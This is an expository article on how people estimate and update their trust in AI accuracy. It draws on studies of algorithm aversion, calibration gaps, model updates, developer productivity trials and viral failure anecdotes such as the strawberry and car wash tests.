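Rounding can't easily explain why some people never changed their estimates, though, because small changes add up over ten rounds. Participants whose estimates didn't visibly change in any of the 30 rounds were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and end of a task. Those who changed their estimates at least once started 30.5 points away and finished 21.1 points away. Experience helped them, but about two-thirds of their error remained after ten rounds, even though they were given the right answer each time.

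People who have encountered errors in ordinary use also report mixed reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group apparently hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Unchanged trust may be sensible, because someone who already expects occasional errors learns little from seeing another.

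### Dropping an algorithm after it errs

This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still better than the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the idea with five studies. Participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done, or ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions, and people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the students and 90% to 97% larger on the states.

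In four of the studies, participants first saw practice forecasts from the model, a person, both or neither, then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus. Seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen the person's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both had seen the model do better than the person.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares those who had seen no forecasts with those who had seen only the model's or only the person's.

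| Study | Model: unseen | Model: seen | Person: unseen | Person: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, against own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| States, against own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| States, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, against someone else's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model generally fell further than confidence in the person, even though the person's mistakes were bigger. In the last study, where the person was a stranger, confidence in the two fell by almost the same amount, though still slightly more for the model. Some of the leniency in the other studies may therefore have been towards oneself.

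None of these drops is large, but a small drop can change someone's choice between two options, because people switch as soon as one seems worse than the other. If Ana thinks she can plan 75% of trips well herself, even the half-rate update from 80% to 72.5% is enough to make her stop using the AI entirely. The same person can therefore update too little and still show algorithm aversion.

Counting can't explain the whole effect, because participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the person, yet most of those with equal confidence bet on the person. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) offers two possible reasons why people become averse to algorithms after seeing errors: they expect too much of algorithms to begin with, and they doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

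Participants in these studies also had to rely on the algorithm entirely or not at all, a choice chatbot users rarely face. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users who can correct a flawed paragraph likewise have less reason to stop using the model.

### When people prefer the algorithm

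*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the person. Later papers nevertheless cited those studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and her coauthors ran six experiments that suggest people start out trusting them. In one, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on an algorithm's advice and 149 on other people's.

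The effect also appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. It weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Experienced forecasters who worked in national security relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

People tend to favour an algorithm's advice over another person's when they haven't seen the algorithm fail, and to turn against it when they have, especially if the alternative is their own judgment. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis that combined 163 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs personal treatment. For example, many patients want a human doctor to check them for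 skin cancer even if an AI is more accurate, because they feel that their own circumstances matter.

Study design can also affect the results. According to the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know*, people favour human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but rate human and AI advice equally when they only have to evaluate it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that how researchers describe each adviser affects how competent it seems, and that appreciation declines as people learn more about the adviser's accuracy.

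Aversion may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments. It found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which fell close to zero in the most recent years.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five difficult questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, with an adviser. Each question had two possible answers, and the adviser argued for an assigned one. In one experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and participants were not told which. After the discussion, participants chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The gap was present on the first question, before either adviser had a track record.

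This differs somewhat from the appreciation that Logg and her coauthors found, because their participants received identical advice under different labels. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers did, and 94% of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI. It may have been more persuasive because its arguments were better, or just because it made more of them.

GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the fifth question if it had been right on all four earlier ones, compared with 55% if it had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. As in the 2015 studies, people reacted more strongly to the machine's record than to a person's. But they showed no sign of abandoning the machine for a human, since GPT-5 with two errors was still at least as persuasive as a person with none.

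In another of the experiments, participants learned after each of four questions that GPT-4.5 had answered wrongly, yet 61% of them accepted its answer to the fifth. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately picked a fifth question on which participants had little confidence. With Ana's prior of 8 successes and 2 failures, four more failures lower her belief to 57%, and advice that is right 57% of the time is still better than a guess. A user who started afresh would be down to 17% and would do best to choose the opposite of the adviser's recommendation. When the final question was one that participants had answered correctly and felt 95% sure about, an adviser with four errors persuaded only 21% of them, while one with a perfect record persuaded 67%.

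People can count failures only if they find out about them. When Jones and colleagues withheld the right answers, the adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of participants on the fifth question, compared with 90% for the one that had been right four times.

### First impressions and the order of answers

The counting formula gives Ana 65% whether the five good trips come first or last. For real people, the order may matter. Suppose a user's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after each success and a tenth of the way towards 0% after each failure. Starting at 80%, this user would finish at 52% if the failures came last and at 69% if the successes did.

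In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed that people can give too much weight to either the earliest or the latest evidence, depending on how it is presented and judged. In studies by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, users' first impressions of an AI system shaped what they expected of it and how much they relied on it. Other work suggests that these impressions can change with time.

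In the data behind *The Belief Update Gate*, 36% to 37% of reported beliefs changed in each of the first three rounds, and about 29% to 33% changed in each later round. First impressions could explain this decline, but so could Bayesian updating, because each new answer is a smaller share of the total evidence. For someone with a prior worth ten answers, the first answer makes up one eleventh of the evidence and the tenth makes up one twentieth.

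First impressions can also last because people who stop using a model don't see later successes that might change their minds. If everyone gave up after a single failure, a model that is right 80% of the time would lose a fifth of its users on the first question. A user with Ana's prior might well stay, since one failure lowers her estimate only from 80% to 73%, while it lowers the estimate of someone who starts afresh from 50% to 33%.

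A bad experience with one system can also make people less willing to trust or use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In a 2025 study by Aikaterini Manoli and colleagues, participants who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and they generalized more from one AI to others than from one person to others. The second study concerns moral behaviour, so its findings may not apply to wrong answers. Some generalizing is reasonable when systems share a weakness, as many current models do with questions about images, but it is less reasonable to avoid a strong model because a weak one failed at a different task.

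### When the model changes

The formula assumes that the model being judged stays the same. Developers update their models often, and an update can make a user's correct belief wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that an update that makes the AI more accurate can make the person and the AI less accurate as a team.

Suppose a user has equal numbers of A and B tasks and gets 70% of either kind right when working alone. The old model gets 95% of A tasks and 40% of B tasks right, so the user has learned to give it only the A tasks. The new model gets 80% of A tasks and 90% of B tasks right.

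| | A tasks | B tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| User with the old model | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| New model alone | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| User with the new model and old habits | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The model's average has risen by 17.5 points, but the user's results have fallen by 7.5. If the user notices and hands over both kinds of task, the average rises to 85%. Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits what users have already learned. They found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes areas, and proposed penalising a new version for errors that the old one didn't make.

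*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) summarises a related experiment by the same group, in which joint performance dropped sharply after an update and recovered as users relearned what the system could do. Relearning is hard when users can't see how or why an update has changed a system, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity". A doctor might enter the same symptoms before and after an update and get two different diagnoses, and the newer one isn't necessarily right.

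Retraining can leave users with an outdated picture of a system, and *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that changes to the interface, human oversight or other software the system depends on can do the same. Users may not notice even when a system gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept their trust after an update had lowered performance. This research mostly concerns specialised decision aids. The problem is probably harder for chatbot users, because one update can change thousands of abilities at once.

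People who carefully count an AI's right answers can still greatly underestimate a newer model if they combine its results with an older model's. A user who tried ten clock faces on the best model of September 2025 would have seen about one right answer. With a model from a year later, they would see about seven. The combined record is 8 out of 20, or 40%, although the new model's real rate is about 67%. Someone who had tested the old model on a hundred clocks and seen 13 right answers would have 20 right out of 110 after the same ten new answers, and would estimate the new model's rate at 18%.

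## Judging answers that the user cannot check

Ana lowered her estimate of the model's trip planning from 80% to 65% because she knew that five of its ten plans were wrong. If she had noticed only one of the five errors, she would have counted nine successes and one failure, and the same formula would have raised her estimate to 17 / 20, or 85%. Her estimate would have moved in the wrong direction even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly.

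Unnoticed errors also make a model look more even than it is. If it succeeds with probability p, and the user notices a share c of its errors and counts everything else as a success, then

perceived success rate = 1 − c × (1 − p)

If a user notices only one in five errors from the model that gets 95% of A tasks and 40% of B tasks right, they would perceive its accuracy as 99% on A and 88% on B. The real gap of 55 points would look like 11, because the formula multiplies every difference by c, which is 0.2 here. Using the model more won't correct these estimates and will only make the user more confident in them.

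### Judging by how an answer reads

People who can't check an answer's facts can still judge how it is written. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reviews experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not the facts were right. People also trusted answers that contained references, even invented or irrelevant ones, until they looked the references up.

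Someone who can write three clear, detailed paragraphs about tax law has probably studied it. But a language model can write that way about almost anything, so the quality of its prose is much weaker evidence that it is right.

Fluency can also stop people from checking answers. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially in novices. The effect predates chatbots. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study in which Koriat and Bjork found that learners became strongly overconfident when material felt fluent.

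*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey in which 68% of users said they had experienced a hallucination. More than half of these users had recognised it by the poor quality of the content, a method that would miss a well-written falsehood. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Another checked answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear, and so would not check plausible mistakes. Although 38% said they always verify the model's output, some of them accepted its summaries without question.

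### The calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. A model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference between this internal confidence and users' confidence in the same answer. Since either could be wrong, the study checked both against the correct answers.

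The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then told it which option it had chosen and asked it to explain the choice. Participants read the question and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For trivia questions, which had no options, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The first experiment had 122 participants, who judged 40 answers each.

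To calculate calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 20 answers, of which 14 are right, and 60% sure of each of another 20, of which 12 are right. The user's confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and matches it in the second, so the error is 0.10.

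They also calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a person is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. If a model is right 55% of the time and someone says "55%" about every answer, their calibration error is zero but their AUC is only 0.5.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | multiple choice | multiple choice | trivia |
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
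| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, users | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, users | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time. Users did so only about 59% of the time. This result was nearly the same for all three models.

The calibration results are less consistent. Users' calibration error was about 0.16 higher than the model's for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 higher for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 higher for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions also matters. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which included more questions where the model's confidence was low. GPT-4o mini got 85% right in the full trivia sample but 63% in the experiment, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.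 The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2's accuracy hardly changed (51% to 50%) and its users had the largest error.

The explanations may also have been more one-sided than those in an ordinary chat, because the model was prompted to defend an answer it had already given. A model that reasons before it answers might express some doubt in that reasoning.

### Longer explanations

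In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one. Participants treated "I am not sure" as a warning, so developers can convey doubt through wording if they match it to the model's internal confidence.

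Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write convincing explanations for doubtful answers. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also continue with the text that best fits that answer, which will usually be an argument for it.

Participants who answered multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%. The models' usual accuracy was about 50%, so people were somewhat better than chance at choosing which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones.

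All three models are now out of date. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### How sure the model says it is

A user could ask the model how confident it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They tended to be overconfident on hard logic problems from the US law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

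Those sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model predicts the age at which they will die. It also estimates the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from US government life tables.

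| | Average stated confidence | Average real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The model's real chance of being right rises by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but its stated confidence rises by only 46. A user who believed the stated confidence would think the model's performance was just over half as uneven as it is. They would rely on the model too much where it is weak and spend time checking answers where it is strong. A general warning about overconfidence would correct the hard cases but worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

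People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, than in the six chat models.

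| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, was the extreme case. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its stated confidence must have barely changed as questions got harder. Models that reason before answering are now common, and the strongest ones of late 2026 may state their confidence more accurately than the overall averages suggest. But estimating a lifespan is a favourable test, because a model can see from the question that a one-year margin is harder to hit than a twenty-year one. A model shown a picture of a clock has no similar cue that it tends to misread clocks.

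### Judging one's own results

People who use AI for a task also have to judge the joint result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. The published version, from October 2025, added a second study with 452 people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that AI users in the first study scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

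Participants had a reason to estimate their own scores accurately, because the researchers promised extra pay for doing so. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from a Finnish research institute, reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per problem. Often they copied in the question and accepted the reply. These users were in effect estimating ChatGPT's score, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants also found hard.

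People overestimate themselves without AI too. In a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, the weakest quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile. This tendency of low performers to overrate themselves most became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, the effect largely disappeared, and everyone tended to overestimate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that people normally judge their skill partly by what they produce, and that AI lets a novice produce work that looks like an expert's. The effect may also have disappeared for a simpler reason: if nearly everyone hands in ChatGPT's answers, their scores will be similar, leaving few low performers to show it.

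Knowing more about AI didn't help. HIIT reports that users who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident.

### Feeling faster

Software developers can usually test whether their code works, but they can't easily check whether AI saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

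Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. A developer who thought those 119 minutes were a 20% saving would estimate the time without AI at about 149 minutes. The developers had recorded the times themselves, so they knew how long each task took, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

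That slowdown appears to have ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If 18% is about right, the developers' belief that AI saved them a fifth of their time went from badly wrong to nearly correct in under a year, even if their judgment did not improve.

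The newest measurement, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot from November that compares two models rather than AI with no AI. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

Self-reports remain hard to interpret. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Part of the difference may be real, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard that their project doesn't much need. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of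 tenfold or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work to check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

People's impressions of AI can also worsen while the models improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI probably did not become that much less useful. Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting its output, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

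A developer can also be right that AI saves them time but wrong about the benefit to the company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but output didn't rise as much. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Developers notice that they write code faster, but some of the extra work falls to reviewers.

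### Experts outside their own field

The share of errors that people notice should depend on what they know. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both medicine and law. A doctor notices three-quarters of its medical errors but only a tenth of its legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. By the formula above, the doctor would rate it at 85% in medicine and 98% in law, and the lawyer would give the opposite ratings. Each would think the model was weaker in the field they knew better, though it is equally accurate in both.

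Experts may catch a model's errors in their own field and still trust it too much elsewhere, but this is a conjecture. A proper test would have the same experts judge a model's answers both inside and outside their field, which the studies below didn't do.

*Knowing About Knowing* cites research in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a subject relied less on an intelligent assistant, although they said they trusted it more. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. AI helped everyone brainstorm equally well, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work. They may have missed errors that an expert would have caught, or been less skilled at the parts they did themselves.

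Steyvers and colleagues, however, found that people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better calibrated about GPT-3.5's answers than people who rated it lower, and not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But few participants were experts. The median self-rating ranged from 30% to 45% across topics, on questions where guessing would score 25%.

Some users also say they are more careful outside their own field. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. The less able they were to judge an answer, the more likely they were to verify it. Others who didn't check gave reasons such as "I thought ChatGPT was reputable".

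An expert who catches errors might also become more sceptical about every subject. In the trivia experiment by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, people with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. If doctors generalise in the same way, catching errors in medicine should make them trust the model less on law too. But the trivia players who received feedback learned their partner's real scores on every topic, while a doctor who reads a fluent legal answer gets no score. Each answer that seems fine may slowly restore the trust that the medical errors removed.

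## Anecdotes, demonstrations and news reports

Other people hear about an AI error only if someone notices it and thinks it worth sharing. A subtle mistake about tax law will rarely spread this way, but a miscount of the letters in a word easily can, because anyone can check it in seconds and it makes the model look silly. The failures that circulate are therefore unrepresentative of the model's failures overall, and they are a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

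### From ten million uses to a feed

Suppose people use a model 10 million times in a week and it fails once in every 1,000 uses. People find failures more interesting than successes, so they post 1 failure in 100 but only 1 success in 100,000.

| | Uses | Share posted | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 9,990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 100 |

Someone who read all 200 posts would see a model that fails half the time, although its real failure rate is 0.1%. In general,

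odds of failure in the feed = real odds of failure × (share of failures posted / share of successes posted)

The last factor is 1,000 here. A reader who knew that could work back to the true rate, but in practice nobody knows it.

A feed can also hide progress. Suppose the next version of a model fails a tenth as often, so weekly failures drop from 10,000 to 1,000. If rarer failures are more surprising and people now post 1 in 10 of them instead of 1 in 100, the feed still contains 100 failures a week, and the model looks no better than before.

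Demonstrations can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of filming at least one success. The recording can be genuine, but viewers who never hear about the other attempts may think the model can do the task every time.

Websites that collect anecdotes add another layer of selection. The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026) draws on a Hacker News thread that asked for one simple thing that models repeatedly get wrong. Everyone who answered had to describe a failure, so the thread would look much the same for a good model as for a bad one. One user uploaded photographs of birds and got egregious mistakes on about one in ten. The headline comes from a single photograph, for which ChatGPT named the wrong bird and described tail feathers that weren't visible. The article also gives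 the one-in-ten rate, which is much harder to remember than the invented feathers.

### What one anecdote can establish

A genuine anecdote shows that a particular success or failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Readers also can't tell which version of the model was responsible or what the prompt was unless the person who posts the anecdote includes those details.

How an anecdote reaches someone affects how much they should learn from it. Ana began with a prior worth 8 successes and 2 failures, which put her estimate of the model's success rate at 80%. If a friend tries the model once and would have told her the result either way, a failure should lower her estimate to 73%. If she instead reads about ten failures online and counts them the same way, her estimate falls to 8 / 20, or 40%. But at the posting rates above, there would still be ten such posts a week if the model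 failed only once in 10,000 uses, so they should hardly change her estimate.

A single example is sometimes enough, because it shows that something is possible. It can disprove a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. A single success is also enough when the result, such as a mathematical proof, stays useful once someone has checked it. But someone who uses a model to identify birds relies on every answer, so they need to know how often it is right.

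### Counting letters

In the summer of 2024, people were sharing chatbots' wrong answers to the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" On 10 August, legoktm (2024) showed in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* that ChatGPT could count them by writing and running a short Python program. But users had to tell it to do this, which meant knowing in advance that it would otherwise fail.

On 27 August 2024, TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* reported that GPT-4o and Claude both counted two r's in the word, and took this as a sign that "these things don't have brains." Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes an exchange that Inc published the next day, in which the user spelled out the word to show all three r's and ChatGPT still answered that there were two. The way these models split text into tokens is enough to explain the error, so it is weak evidence for TechCrunch's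 broader claim.

On 12 September, OpenAI released its next model, o1-preview, whose code name happened to be Strawberry. 16x Prompt's *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, a company blog post, reported that the new model counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. But Tangermann's *OpenAI’s New “Strawberry” AI Is Still Making Idiotic Mistakes* reported that early testers found it miscounting letters. Both accounts could be accurate, since a model can get one word right and others wrong. A correct answer to a famous question is also weaker evidence of a general fix, because the answer is widely available online and developers can train on it.

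In December, in a comment on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman was still asking why developers kept using a method that had failed so publicly. In August 2026, The AI Downside quoted a Hacker News user who said that advanced models are bad at working out the length of a string of text. The weakness seems to have lasted two years in some form, though the quoted complaint includes neither a model name nor a failure rate.

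### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to users across the United States. Within days people were posting screenshots in which the feature recommended putting glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, or eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

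Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied on 30 May in a blog post, *AI Overviews: About last week*. Reid acknowledged the odd answers, listed fixes such as limits on satire and on advice from user-written pages, and pointed out that many other screenshots were fake. Before the real screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat. People had looked for questions that would break the feature, which helps find weaknesses but is a poor way to measure how common they are.

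Reid also reported that AI Overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. An Overview could be false without breaking any policy, so readers still couldn't tell how often the feature was wrong.

Press coverage then became a source for the answers. In June The Verge reported that a search for how much glue to add to pizza still produced a recommendation, now drawn from a Business Insider article by a reporter who had made and eaten the glue pizza.

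### Walking to the car wash

The car wash question that Karpathy's model got wrong began as a post on the social network Mastodon in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces it to a user called Kevin, who had asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and found that all four said to walk.

The press drew much wider conclusions from the car wash test. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* presented it as reassurance that machines won't take everyone's jobs. IBM published a rebuttal called *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. The test couldn't settle anything about jobs, whether the answer was right or wrong. Other people began to measure how common the failure was.

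For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the same question once and then ten more times. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers, so it has an interest in showing that the models are unreliable. In the single run, 11 models gave the correct answer, which was to drive. In the longer test, five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right, and 106 of the 530 answers were correct. The single run gave a good estimate of the group's accuracy (21%, compared with 20% in the longer test) but a poor one for individual models, since six of the 11 that had passed it failed at least once in the ten later tries.

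The prompt also had a large effect. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. It was never right when given only the question, and it was right 30% of the time when also given details of the user's car and location. When told to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) then tested this instruction on the newer Sonnet 4.6. The model was right 100 times out of 100 when the instruction was used alone, but only 0% to 30% of the time when the instruction was part of a long prompt like those in real products. People who post "Claude fails the car wash test" and people who reply "not for me" may therefore both be right.

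*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked for the cause by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and comparing the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking over driving to the car wash in all six wordings. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had little consistent effect. The models were apparently reacting to the distance rather than the purpose of the trip.

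*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the problem extends well beyond cars. Its 1,145 questions combine distracting numbers with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. On *BrainBench* (2026), a separate set of brainteasers, models averaged 40% accuracy on questions with a hidden physical requirement.

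These percentages also come from selected questions. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model got wrong and rewrote those that were too easy for it, so their benchmark, like a feed of failures, is weighted toward mistakes. They say it can't estimate how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. They also found that models could often state the missing common sense once the distracting task was removed.

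Still, Kevin's joke on social media deserves some credit for pointing researchers to a weakness that earlier benchmarks of flawed questions hadn't covered. According to Wu and colleagues, those benchmarks mostly used factual or logical errors, and left open whether models would notice a physically impossible plan behind a calculation. The researchers then found out how far the weakness extended and what reduced it. It persisted at least into May, when chorrocks repeated the test in *The Carwash Test, Part II* and scored 11 of 51 runs as clear passes, 21 as failures and the rest in between.

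### Stories of success

In February 2026 the investor Matt Shumer claimed in an essay that AI threatened any job done in front of a computer. Eadicicco describes the essay and the reaction to it in the CNN report *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. Shumer wrote that he told an AI what an app should do and roughly how it should look, and that it then wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, tested the app and made decisions about taste.

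Some experts doubted that even a paid plan could do this, partly because Shumer was vague about the model and the app. Shumer told CNN that the model was mainly GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity" and made for testing. Shumer was also less credible because AI researchers had accused Shumer in 2024 of exaggerating a model's performance, and Shumer had apologised. But the coding part of the story is plausible, because Karpathy had more or less stopped writing code by hand by March.

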